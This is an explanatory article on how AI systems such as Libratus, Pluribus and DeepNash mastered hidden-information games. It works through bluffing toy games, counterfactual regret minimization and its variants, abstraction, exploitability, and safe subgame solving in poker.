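# How AI systems came to beat humans at games with hidden information, from Libratus to Stratego, and what carries over to continuous physical games

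## What hidden information changes about playing a game

In an imperfect-information game, some player knows something relevant that another does not. Poker is the usual example, since each player holds cards that the others cannot see. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player can see where every enemy piece stands but not which piece it is. Chess, checkers and Go are perfect-information games, in which both players can see the whole position.

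Computers first beat the best humans at games in which both players see the whole position, passing them at checkers and chess in the 1990s and at Go in 2016. These programs relied heavily on lookahead, which means trying a move, trying the replies, judging the positions that result, and choosing the move that leads to the best of them. Poker took longer, although it is one of the oldest subjects in game theory. *The Endgame in Poker* traces mathematical models of it back to a chapter by Émile Borel in 1938 and another by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Between 2017 and 2026, a series of AI systems reached or passed top human play in no-limit poker, Diplomacy, Stratego and a form of chess in which players see only part of the board. A newer and less settled question is how much of their method carries over to games of continuous motion, such as pursuit or missile defence,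 where nobody can list the possible moves.

### Trees, information sets and policies

Game theorists draw a game as a tree. Each node is a state of the game, each branch is a move by a player or by chance (such as dealing a card), and each path ends in a payoff for every player. A chess player always knows which node the game has reached, but a poker player cannot tell the node where the opponent holds two aces from the node where the opponent holds a seven and a two.

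An information set, or infostate, is the set of all situations a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with dice. Two players roll two dice each, one in the open and one that only the roller sees. Based on what both players can see, the two hidden dice could show any of 36 combinations. Each player also knows their own hidden die, which leaves six combinations in that player's information set.

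A policy, or strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each move in each information set. It must give the same probabilities at every node in a set because the player cannot tell those nodes apart. A game is zero-sum if whatever one side wins, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one, though often only if the players randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each throw with probability one third.

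### A bluffing game in full

Bluffing requires private information, which rock-paper-scissors lacks, but a slightly larger game can show what a bluff is. The pot starts with 1 chip. Player A is dealt a winning or a losing hand with equal chance and looks at it. Player B knows the odds but not the hand. A can check or bet 1 chip. If A bets, B can fold, which gives A the pot, or call by matching the bet. After a check or a call, A takes the whole pot if the hand is a winning one, and otherwise B does.

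| A's hand | A's move | B's reply | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winning | check | none | 1 | 0 |
| losing | check | none | 0 | 1 |
| either | bet | fold | 1 | 0 |
| winning | bet | call | 2 | −1 |
| losing | bet | call | −1 | 2 |

Ferguson and Ferguson call the general form of this game Basic Endgame, and real poker comes close to it. In five-card stud, for example, A may show a five, six, seven and eight against B's pair of kings, and A wins only if A's face-down card completes the straight.

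The tree has three information sets: A with a winning hand, A with a losing hand, and B facing a bet. With a winning hand, A gets 1 chip by checking, while betting brings 1 if B folds and 2 if B calls, so A should always bet. The two unknowns are x, the probability that A bets a losing hand (a bluff), and y, the probability that B calls a bet.

B's best choice depends on x, the fraction of losing hands on which A bluffs. In half of all deals, A has a winning hand and bets, and B loses 1 chip by calling. In a fraction x/2 of all deals, A bluffs, and B gains 2 chips by calling. Folding gains B nothing. Averaged over all deals, always calling is therefore worth x − 1/2 chips more to B than always folding. B should always fold if x is below 1/2 and always call if x is above 1/2. At x = 1/2, the two choices are equally good for B.

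Now A with a losing hand. A bluff earns 1 chip when B folds and loses 1 when B calls, for an average of 1 − 2y, against 0 for checking. These are equal at y = 1/2. Put together, A's average takings are

V(x, y) = ½(1 + y) + ½x(1 − 2y) = ¾ − (x − ½)(y − ½).

In the last form of the expression, the product is zero if A bluffs with exactly half the losing hands, so A takes 0.75 whatever B does. The product is also zero if B calls exactly half the time, so A takes 0.75 however often A bluffs. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and the game is worth 0.75 to A.

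Suppose instead that A never bluffs. Then V = ½ + y/2, and once B notices, B can fold to every bet and hold A to 0.5. If A always bluffs, V = 1 − y/2, and once B notices, B can call every bet and again hold A to 0.5. A policy's exploitability is how much more it loses against its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium policy would, so both of these policies have an exploitability of 0.25.

The halves come from the particular stakes. For a pot p, a bet b and a probability P that A's hand wins, Ferguson and Ferguson derive a bluffing probability of (b/(p + b)) · (P/(1 − P)) and a calling probability of p/(p + b). When the bet is larger, A therefore bluffs more often and B calls less often. B's calling rate does not depend on P. The mixing stops once P is high enough. If the pot and bet both equal 1, this happens above two-thirds, where A bets every hand and B does best to fold.

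### The worth of a move depends on how often it is made

Facebook AI (2019) contrasts chess, where a good move stays good even if the player makes it every time and the opponent knows it is coming, with poker, where a bluff works only if it is not too frequent. In the game above, B's call is worth −1 if A never bluffs, 0 if A bluffs half the losing hands, and +½ if A always bluffs. B sees the same pot and the same bet in all three cases, so the value of the position can't be calculated without specifying how A plays.

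This is why ordinary lookahead fails. A program that has the correct equilibrium values and is choosing for A with a losing hand finds that checking and bluffing are both worth 0. Those values don't show that A should bluff half the time. If the program settles the tie by always checking, it has adopted the never-bluff policy, and an observant B can take a quarter of a chip per hand from it.

A poker program also cannot solve one part of the game in isolation, the way a chess program can solve an endgame without considering openings. B's right answer to a bet depends on what A would have done with the other hand, in a situation that may never have come up. Brown and Sandholm's paper on Libratus, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, gives this as a reason why a poker program must take the strategy for the whole game into account.

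### What an equilibrium guarantees

The systems for two-player games aim for equilibrium because, in a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent, even one who knows the policy in advance. If A plays an equilibrium policy, then by definition B cannot get more than B's equilibrium payoff by switching to another policy. Since A loses only what B gains, A's payoff cannot fall below its equilibrium level.

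That payoff can still be negative if the rules favour the other side. In the bluffing game, each player has put half a chip into the pot, so A's 0.75 is a net gain of 0.25, and B loses 0.25 a hand even when playing perfectly. Swapping seats after every hand cancels the advantage. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, therefore state that an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average if the game favours neither side or the players alternate seats.

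The equilibrium policy can, however, win less than is possible against a weak opponent. If B folds every time, A could bluff every time and win the full chip, while the equilibrium policy still averages 0.75. Always bluffing is risky, though, because a B who notices and starts calling reduces A's average to 0.5. An equilibrium player profits only from outright errors, such as A checking a winning hand, which wins 1 chip when a bet against an equilibrium B would have averaged 1.5. Large games offer many chances for such errors, so a program that makes no attempt to read its opponents can still beat them.

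With three or more players, or with partly shared interests, the guarantee fails. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, it is an equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

### How large the games are

Most of the poker results concern heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear over the course of the hand. In each of four betting rounds, a player may bet any whole-dollar amount from a set minimum up to everything they have left. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted about 6.4 × 10^161 information sets in the version that research programs play against each other, where each player starts with $20,000 and the forced opening bets, or blinds, are $50 and $100. Solving it exactly with counterfactual regret minimization,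 the standard way to compute a poker strategy, would need about 10^162 bytes of memory.

Most of that size comes from the betting. An earlier version with $400 a side and blinds of $1 and $2 has the same ratio of chips to blinds but far fewer possible bet sizes, and the count drops to about 10^48. Johanson remarks that a player probably gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when $20,000 is at stake. Size alone also does not explain why poker was hard. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts Go at a comparable size, about 10^170 decision points, and lookahead had already worked in Go.

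In hold'em, a 52-card deck yields only 1,326 two-card hands, so a program can list every hand the opponent might hold and assign a probability to each. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the first four rows of their side of the board, and there are far too many possible arrangements to list. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at over 10^33. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^66 as the figure for each player, but that is the count for both armies together. The difference in hidden information between the two games matters more for what follows than the total number of positions, because the methods that won at poker need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows.

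Poker researchers measure both winnings and exploitability in mbb/game, or thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. If it is $100, 1 mbb is ten cents. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game, because the two players take turns posting the big blind and the small blind, which is half as large. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/game, or $9.10 a hand at those stakes. Moravčík and colleagues quote a description of this as a "huge margin of victory".

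### Learning a policy by self-play

Nobody can store a separate set of probabilities for 10^161 information sets, but a program can use a smaller stand-in game or a neural network instead. A policy network takes a description of what a player has seen and returns a probability for each move. It generalizes from similar situations, so it doesn't need a stored entry for each one. A value network predicts the outcome from a position without playing out the rest of the game. The position is enough input in chess or Go, but B's call shows that it isn't enough in the bluffing game, so a value network for poker also needs the probabilities of the hands each player may hold.

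The training data usually come from self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and shifts toward whatever has worked. Naive self-play cycles through the same policies. If the two players in the bluffing game take turns adopting the best reply to each other's last policy, they never settle on the half-and-half solution. A never bluffs, so B learns to fold every time. A then learns to bluff every time, B learns to call every time, and A goes back to never bluffing.

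Counterfactual regret minimization gets around this by averaging the policies it passes through. The other main cure is regularization, a term in the training objective that pulls the policy toward a reference policy or toward randomness, so that it cannot swing so far. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a policy π and a reference ρ in the same information set is

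KL(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / ρ(a) ),

summed over the available moves a; it is zero when the two agree and grows as π favours moves that ρ seldom makes.

### The systems in order

In early 2017, Libratus started with a coarse strategy computed in advance for a simplified game, then worked out a finer one for the rest of the hand during play. DeepStack, from the same months, introduced a sound way to look only a few moves ahead in poker. Pluribus (2019) handled more than two players. Earlier poker programs could search while playing but not while learning, and ReBeL (2020), by Brown and colleagues, did both. Stratego has too many possible hidden arrangements to list, so DeepNash (2022) learned to play it without any search. Later that year, Cicero played Diplomacy, where a player has to win allies by negotiating in ordinary language. Obscuro (2025) returned to search for Fog of War chess,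 which also has too many hidden positions to list. Ataraxos (2025) did the same for Stratego, using a network that generates likely identities for the opponent's unseen pieces.

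## Computing a strategy by counterfactual regret minimization

Libratus, DeepStack, Pluribus and ReBeL all rely on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). CFR is a form of self-play. At every information set, each player keeps a running total of how much better each move would have done, and shifts probability toward the moves with the highest totals. The average of all the policies used during self-play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

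### Regret matching at a single decision

A player's regret for a move is the payoff that the move would have brought, minus the payoff that the player's policy did bring. Regret matching, a rule that the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, adds up these differences over T rounds of play:

R_T(a) = Σₜ [ uₜ(a) − uₜ(σₜ) ].

Here uₜ(a) is what move a would have earned in round t, and uₜ(σₜ) is what the policy σₜ earned on average. The next policy gives no probability to moves with negative totals and plays the others in proportion to their totals:

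σ_{T+1}(a) = max(R_T(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R_T(b), 0).

If no total is positive, every move gets the same probability.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors throws rock and loses to paper, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The next policy plays the moves in proportion to these regrets, with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the opponent now throws rock, this policy earns −1/3 on average, while rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −1. Adding the differences of 1/3, 4/3 and −2/3 brings the total regrets to 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, so the policy after that is 1/12, 7/12 and 1/3.

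Whatever the opponent does, the total regret for any move after T rounds is at most Δ√|A|√T, where Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs and |A| is the number of moves. The average regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows.

### From one decision to a whole game

CFR runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set. In principle, a player could instead apply regret matching to complete strategies, treating each one as a single move, but there are far too many of them. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets. It has over 10^86 strategies, even without randomizing, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017).

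Each copy needs a payoff for its own moves. CFR uses the counterfactual value, which for player i at information set I is

v_i(σ, I) = Σ_z π₋ᵢ(z[I]) · π(z[I], z) · u_i(z).

The sum runs over every ending z of the game that passes through I, and z[I] is the node in I on the way to that ending. The first factor is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves leading to the node. The second is the probability that play continues from there to z, and the third is the player's payoff at z. The formula leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier moves, as if the player had been trying to reach I, which is why the value is called counterfactual. The counterfactual regret for a move a is

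r(I, a) = v_i(σ_{I→a}, I) − v_i(σ, I),

where σ_{I→a} is the same set of policies, except that player i always plays a at I.

For example, suppose both players in the previous section's bluffing game start by giving every move probability 1/2. A then has a winning hand and bets it with probability 1/4, and has a losing hand and bets it with probability 1/4. When B faces a bet, calling is worth ¼ · (−1) + ¼ · 2 = ¼ to B, folding is worth 0, and B's current policy of choosing each half the time is worth 1/8. The regrets are 1/8 for calling and −1/8 for folding, so B calls every bet in round two. The table continues the calculation, with both players updating after each round.

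| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bluffs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| B calls | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The latest policies follow the same cycle as in naive self-play, but their averages are much steadier. Over these 20 rounds, A bluffs with 57% of losing hands on average and B calls 60% of bets. With more rounds, both averages approach the equilibrium value of 50%.

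### Why the average policy approaches equilibrium

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at that player's information sets. If regret matching keeps each of these small, no complete strategy would have done much better than the strategies the player used.

The second step links regret to exploitability. Suppose each player's regret per round is at most ε. Any fixed strategy for A earns the same against B's average policy as it would have averaged against the policies B played. A's best reply to B's average policy therefore earns at most ε more than A averaged during play, and the same holds for B. In a zero-sum game the players' average earnings sum to zero, so the two best replies together earn at most 2ε. This bound applies to the average policies, not necessarily to the latest ones. The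 average must weight each round's policy at an information set by the probability that the player's own moves lead there.

Zinkevich and colleagues bound the regret per round by Δ|I|√|A|/√T, where |I| is the number of the player's information sets. Halving the error can thus take four times as many rounds, but CFR needs little memory because it stores only a few numbers for each move at each information set. Their program solved a simplified limit hold'em with 1.65 × 10^12 states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. After 2 billion rounds, which took under 14 days on four processors, its policy was exploitable by 2.2 mbb/game within the simplified game.

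### Variants that cost less or converge faster

Plain CFR goes through the whole game tree in every round. Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR), which Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009) developed, goes through only a random part of it. It divides each sampled payoff by the probability of sampling it, so the regrets are still correct on average. In outcome sampling, each round follows a single play of the game. In external sampling, the algorithm tries all of one player's moves but draws the cards and the opponent's moves at random. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* reports that in a one-card poker game, a round took 28 seconds with plain CFR, 99 microseconds with external sampling and 46 microseconds with outcome sampling.

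MCCFR needs more rounds because samples are noisy, but for external sampling the bound on the number of rounds grows only by a constant factor. Libratus used a version of MCCFR that usually skips moves with very negative regret, which made it three times as fast.

CFR+ keeps the full pass through the tree but needs far fewer passes. It comes from Oskari Tammelin, whom *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as a hobbyist scientist. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, found it at least ten times faster than earlier versions. It makes three changes:

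- It resets any negative regret total to zero after each round.
- The players update in turn, so the second responds to the policy that the first has just adopted.
- Later rounds count for more in the average policy, with round t getting a weight proportional to t.

The bluffing game shows why the reset helps. By the end of round three, A's total for bluffing has fallen to −0.75. B has almost stopped calling by round four, but A doesn't bluff again until round seven because the total must first climb back above zero. With the reset, A would have started bluffing again in round five.

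CFR+ can still be slow when some moves are terrible mistakes. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, give the example of a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round each move has probability 1/3, so the policy earns about −333,333 on average, and the moves that pay 0 and 1 both end up with regrets of about 333,333. The move that pays 1 is better than the move that pays 0 by only 1 per round, so CFR+ takes 471,407 rounds to settle on it completely. Linear CFR takes only 970 rounds because it weights the regrets from round t by t, which soon makes the first round negligible.

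Brown and Sandholm's more general method, discounted CFR, shrinks old totals after every round. After round t, it multiplies positive totals by t^α/(t^α + 1), negative totals by t^β/(t^β + 1), and the accumulated average policy by (t/(t + 1))^γ. Linear CFR sets all three parameters to 1. With α = 3/2, β = 0 and γ = 2, discounted CFR beat CFR+ in every game they tried. But totals for bad moves no longer keep getting more negative, which makes it harder to save time by skipping those moves.

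### Speed and guarantees since 2025

For years, the versions of CFR that were fastest in practice had weaker guarantees than some older, slower gradient-based methods, whose error provably falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of iterations. Predictive regret matching+, the version that usually does best in experiments, adds a guess at the next iteration's regrets before choosing a policy. Its error can fall as slowly as 1/√T, even in a game where each player has only three moves.

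*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) traces the problem to step size. When a player's regret totals are large, a new round changes the policy only slightly. In predictive regret matching+ the totals can shrink again, and the policy can then change sharply from round to round, which makes it harder for the opponent's side of the algorithm to predict. The paper's variant never lets the overall size of the totals fall. It needs no parameter tuning and achieves the 1/T rate, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times the rounds instead of a hundred. For games with several moves in sequence, the proof requires an equilibrium in which no player's own moves rule out any of that player's decision points. In tests on six small games, no algorithm was best in all of them, and the new variant took longer per round.

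Another open question is why updating the players in turn helps so much. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, put the gain at one to two orders of magnitude. A common explanation is that seeing the opponent's newest policy works like a perfect prediction. To test this, they gave a predictive algorithm exactly that information, which it used once and then discarded. On a family of two-by-two games, its final error was 5 to 154 times that of the alternating version, which adds the information to its permanent totals. Three other explanations, tested in their standard forms, also failed to reproduce the speed-up.

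Other researchers have made each round faster. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote CFR as matrix operations that a graphics processor can run in parallel. Across seven games, their program ran up to 3,413 times faster than the C++ version in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library for game research, and up to 18,889 times faster than the Python version. They note that the speed-up does not necessarily make larger games solvable. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up from compiling the game in advance for the graphics processor. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) automates the search for variants of CFR by having a language model rewrite the code that accumulates regrets, turns them into a policy and averages the policies.

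### Limit hold'em, essentially solved

CFR+ made it possible to solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker that people play competitively, without simplifying it first. The rules fix the size of each bet, so a player never has more than three choices. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging those that are equivalent by symmetry. Storing a regret and a probability for every move would have taken 262 terabytes, but Bowling and colleagues compressed the data to under 11. They ran CFR+ for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, completing 1,579 rounds and using 900 core-years of computation. They announced the result in 2015 and named the program Cepheus.

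Its policy is exploitable by 0.986 mbb/game. To decide whether that was close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. A single hand's result has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average still has a standard deviation of about 0.64 mbb/game. Even against a policy that loses 1 mbb/game, this player would have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore call a game "essentially solved" if no one could reliably distinguish the policy from a perfect one in a lifetime of play.

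Cepheus uses the latest policy rather than the average, because the average was more exploitable. This is often the case with CFR+, although the basic theory covers only the average. The solution also puts the dealer's advantage between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game. The dealer should almost always raise or fold as its first action, and Cepheus calls only 0.06% of the time.

Researchers also played older programs against Cepheus, a near-perfect opponent, and the matches showed that a program's win rate is a poor measure of its exploitability. Hyperborean 2009, from the University of Alberta, lost only 18.9 mbb/game to Cepheus but would have lost 440.8 mbb/game to its worst-case opponent.

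### Abstraction for no-limit games

No-limit hold'em has too many possible situations for a program to go through them all even once. Before Libratus, the strongest programs solved an abstraction, a smaller game that merges similar hands and leaves out most bet sizes, and then used the solution to play the real game.

Card abstraction sorts hands into groups called buckets and uses one policy for each bucket. Zinkevich and colleagues ranked hands by the expected square of their chance of winning, which favours hands that could still become very strong or very weak. They divided the starting hands into ten equal buckets and split each bucket into ten whenever new cards appeared. More buckets gave better play, with the ten-bucket program beating a five-bucket version by 20 mbb/game.

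Libratus's precomputed strategy, or blueprint, treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds. In the third, it groups 55 million hands into 2.5 million buckets, an average of 22 per bucket. In the fourth, it groups 2.4 billion hands into 1.25 million buckets, an average of 1,920 per bucket. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, which are nearly the same but can require different play at the highest level. When the best policies for two hands in a bucket differ, updates for one hand move the shared policy away from the best one for the other.

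Action abstraction limits the bet sizes that the blueprint considers. Most are simple fractions or multiples of the pot, based on the sizes that earlier top programs used most. An algorithm chose some of the sizes for bets early in a hand.

### Why rounding a bet is risky

The opponent can still bet any amount. A program that has only an abstract strategy must treat an unlisted bet as a listed one, a step known as action translation. This does little harm if the two sizes are close, but a $150 bet may need a different response from either a $100 or a $200 bet.

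In the bluffing game, the right probability of calling a bet b into a pot p is p/(p + b). For a $100 pot, a program would call a $100 bet 1/2 of the time and a $200 bet 1/3 of the time. The right rate for a $150 bet is 2/5, which would hold the bettor to an average of $80 a hand. If the program rounds the bet down to $100, it calls too often, and the bettor can average $87.50 by betting only winning hands. If it rounds up to $200, it folds too often, and the bettor can average $83.33 by betting every hand. If the program always rounds the same way, the opponent can exploit the same mistake repeatedly by choosing that bet size.

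Brown and Sandholm measured how much an unlisted bet size weakens a program by leaving one of the three bet sizes in a small poker game out of the abstraction. With the best rounding method then available, the program was exploitable by 1,465 mbb/game (thousandths of a big blind per game). Nested subgame solving, which computes a new response to the unlisted bet during play, reduced this to 119 mbb/game.

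### How exploitable the abstraction-based programs were

In no-limit hold'em nobody could compute a program's exact exploitability. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to set a lower limit on it with little computation. Their test player, local best response, can look up the program's probabilities for any hand. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely, except those its own cards rule out. After each move by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would have made that move with it. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming that there will be no more betting unless the program folds at once. Its average winnings give a lower limit on exploitability because it plays legal poker and so cannot win more on average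 than the worst-case opponent would.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. They added a fifth program that used no card abstraction and only two bet sizes, pot and all-in. The table gives the test player's winnings in mbb/game.

| Test player's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | No card abstraction |
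|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also bet the pot or all-in, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Also bet 56 sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Every competition program was exploitable by more than 3,180 mbb/game. Folding every hand loses only 750 mbb/game, so these programs would have done better against a worst-case opponent by always folding. This weakness was not apparent in the 2016 matches among the top three, where less than 24 mbb/game separated the players. Act1 lost the least in this test, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

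The second row suggests that card abstraction is the main cause. Pot-sized and all-in bets are nearly always on the competition programs' lists of bet sizes, so the programs did little or no rounding, yet they still lost thousands of mbb/game. The fifth program shows the effect of rounding alone. The test player lost to it when using only the listed sizes, but won 2,403 mbb/game with other sizes. When the program rounded at random to one of the two nearest listed sizes, instead of always to the closest, the test player still won 1,981.

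These losses assume an opponent who knows the program's whole strategy, whereas a human player would have to infer it from the hands played. The losses to such an opponent could also be larger than the test shows, because the test's player looks only one action ahead. With a fixed amount of memory, a program can distinguish more hands only by preparing for fewer bets. Lisý and Bowling concluded that near-equilibrium play in full no-limit hold'em would probably require a substantially different approach.

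## Re-solving parts of the game during play: Libratus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which uses an abstract strategy only early in a hand. In the last two betting rounds, it computes a more detailed strategy for the current situation, without grouping hands or rounding the opponent's bets.

Each such situation is the start of a subgame, which is the rest of the game from a publicly known point on. In poker, a subgame starts from a particular sequence of bets and shared cards and includes every pair of hands the players might hold. Unlike a chess endgame, it cannot be solved in isolation.

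### Why a subgame has no solution of its own

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show the difficulty. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which brings in $0.50 if it is heads and costs $0.50 if it is tails. Otherwise player 1 plays on, and player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins, and vice versa.

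If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells heads for $0.50 and plays on with tails for $1, an average of $0.75. If player 2 always guesses tails, player 1 plays on with heads for $1 and pays $0.50 to get rid of tails, an average of $0.25. Player 2 does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. Playing on then earns player 1 an average of $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling. Player 1 therefore averages zero, which always selling would guarantee whatever player 2 did. If player 2 guesses heads with probability q, the strategy's exploitability is |q − 1/4| dollars.

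If the selling prices are swapped, so that tails sells for $0.50 and heads for −$0.50, player 2 should now guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing subgame has the same moves and payoffs as before. The right strategy depends on what player 1 could have earned by selling, which is outside the subgame.

### Unsafe solving

To improve its play in a subgame, a program therefore needs some information from the rest of the game, which its blueprint can supply. In the blueprint from Brown and Sandholm's example, player 1 plays on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits the remaining quarter, which gives player 1 the $1. Forfeiting is plainly a mistake, and it represents the less obvious mistakes that a coarse abstraction leaves in a large game. Against this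 blueprint, player 1 can average $0.50 by selling heads and playing on with tails.

The simplest repair is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. If the blueprint has player 1 play on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails, the coin is heads in three out of five cases that reach player 2, so the best reply is to guess heads every time. But player 1 doesn't have to follow the blueprint, and can average $0.75 against that reply by playing on only with tails. The repaired strategy is worse than the one it replaced, so this method is called unsafe subgame solving. Earlier poker programs used it anyway because it often worked.

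### Giving the opponent a way out

Safe subgame solving protects player 2 whatever player 1 did earlier. The program solves an augmented subgame, which gives player 1 an extra choice at the start. Chance first deals player 1 a hand, in this case heads or tails with equal probability. Player 1 can then enter the subgame or take an alternative payoff and stop. Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling published the original version in 2014 under the name re-solving. In that version, the alternative payoff is the most that player 1 could earn in the subgame with that hand against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, that is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails.

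This forces player 2's new strategy to be at least as good as the blueprint against every hand. Player 2 could always keep the blueprint, so a solution cannot let player 1 average more than the alternative payoffs. Player 1 can get the alternative payoff with any hand by not entering, so if entering paid more with even one hand, player 1's average would exceed that limit. Always guessing heads fails this test because player 1 would enter with tails and earn $1 instead of $0.50.

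But safety doesn't guarantee an improvement. Guessing heads with any probability from 1/2 to 3/4 passes the test, and so does the blueprint, even with its forfeits. Re-solving was originally a way to save memory by storing only the values at the start of a subgame and reconstructing the strategy when needed.

A later method, Maxmargin, improves play against every hand at once by making the smallest margin as large as possible. The margin for a hand is its alternative payoff minus what the opponent can earn by entering with it. Without forfeits, the margin is 2q − 1 for heads and 3/2 − 2q for tails, so the smaller of the two is largest at q = 5/8, where both are 1/4. Player 1 can still average $0.375 by selling heads and playing on with tails, but that is less than the $0.50 available against the blueprint.

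### Allowing for the opponent's mistakes

Maxmargin defends more than it needs to against heads, which player 1 should have sold. With heads, selling pays $0.50 and playing on against the blueprint pays nothing, so player 1 gives up $0.50 by playing on. Brown and Sandholm call such a loss a gift. Player 2 can let player 1 earn up to $0.50 more with heads in the subgame without giving player 1 a reason to stop selling, and so can defend better against tails. The program therefore adds the gift to the alternative payoff for heads. Maximizing the smaller margin now gives q = 1/2 and an exploitability of $0.25.

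In hold'em, a seven and a two of different suits is considered the worst starting hand, and a player should fold it immediately. Previous methods would still protect against an opponent who held these cards in the later betting rounds. Brown and Sandholm instead raise the alternative payoff for such a hand by the cost of the mistakes needed to reach that point with it. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), a report from the technology site Engadget, gives Sandholm's example of a player who loses $372 through a mistake. Libratus can then give back up to $372 and be no worse off.

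The program must not use the same gift twice. Suppose that after player 1 plays on, a public coin flip leads to one of two identical guessing subgames, and that playing on with heads is worth $0 under the blueprint. If player 2 changed its strategy in only the first subgame, player 1 could earn as much as $1 there with heads, because player 1 would reach it only half the time and would still average $0.50. But a program that re-solves whichever subgame comes up in effect changes both. Player 1 would then earn $1 with heads in each, and would do better by playing on than by selling. A limit of $0.50 in each subgame avoids this.

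A gift can also be smaller than it looked. If selling led to further play, the program would re-solve that part too, which might lower the value of selling. To keep the guarantee, Brown and Sandholm count only what the opponent could have earned from a move that ends the game immediately, such as folding.

### Estimating what perfect play would concede

Even with the gift, player 2 guesses heads twice as often as it should. The alternative payoff for tails is still $0.50 because the blueprint tends to forfeit, whereas good play would limit that payoff to −$0.50. Libratus therefore replaces the blueprint's worst-case values with estimates of what the opponent would earn against the best strategy available. With exact values of $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails, the only probability of guessing heads that leaves neither margin negative is the equilibrium, q = 1/4.

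The table compares the methods on Coin Toss.

| Player 2's method | Guesses heads | Playing on with heads earns | Playing on with tails earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, forfeits 1/4 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | always | −$1 | $1 | $0.75 |
| Re-solving, no forfeits | 1/2 to 3/4 | −$0.50 to $0 | $0 to $0.50 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | −$0.25 | $0.25 | $0.375 |
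| Maxmargin with the gift | 1/2 | $0 | $0 | $0.25 |
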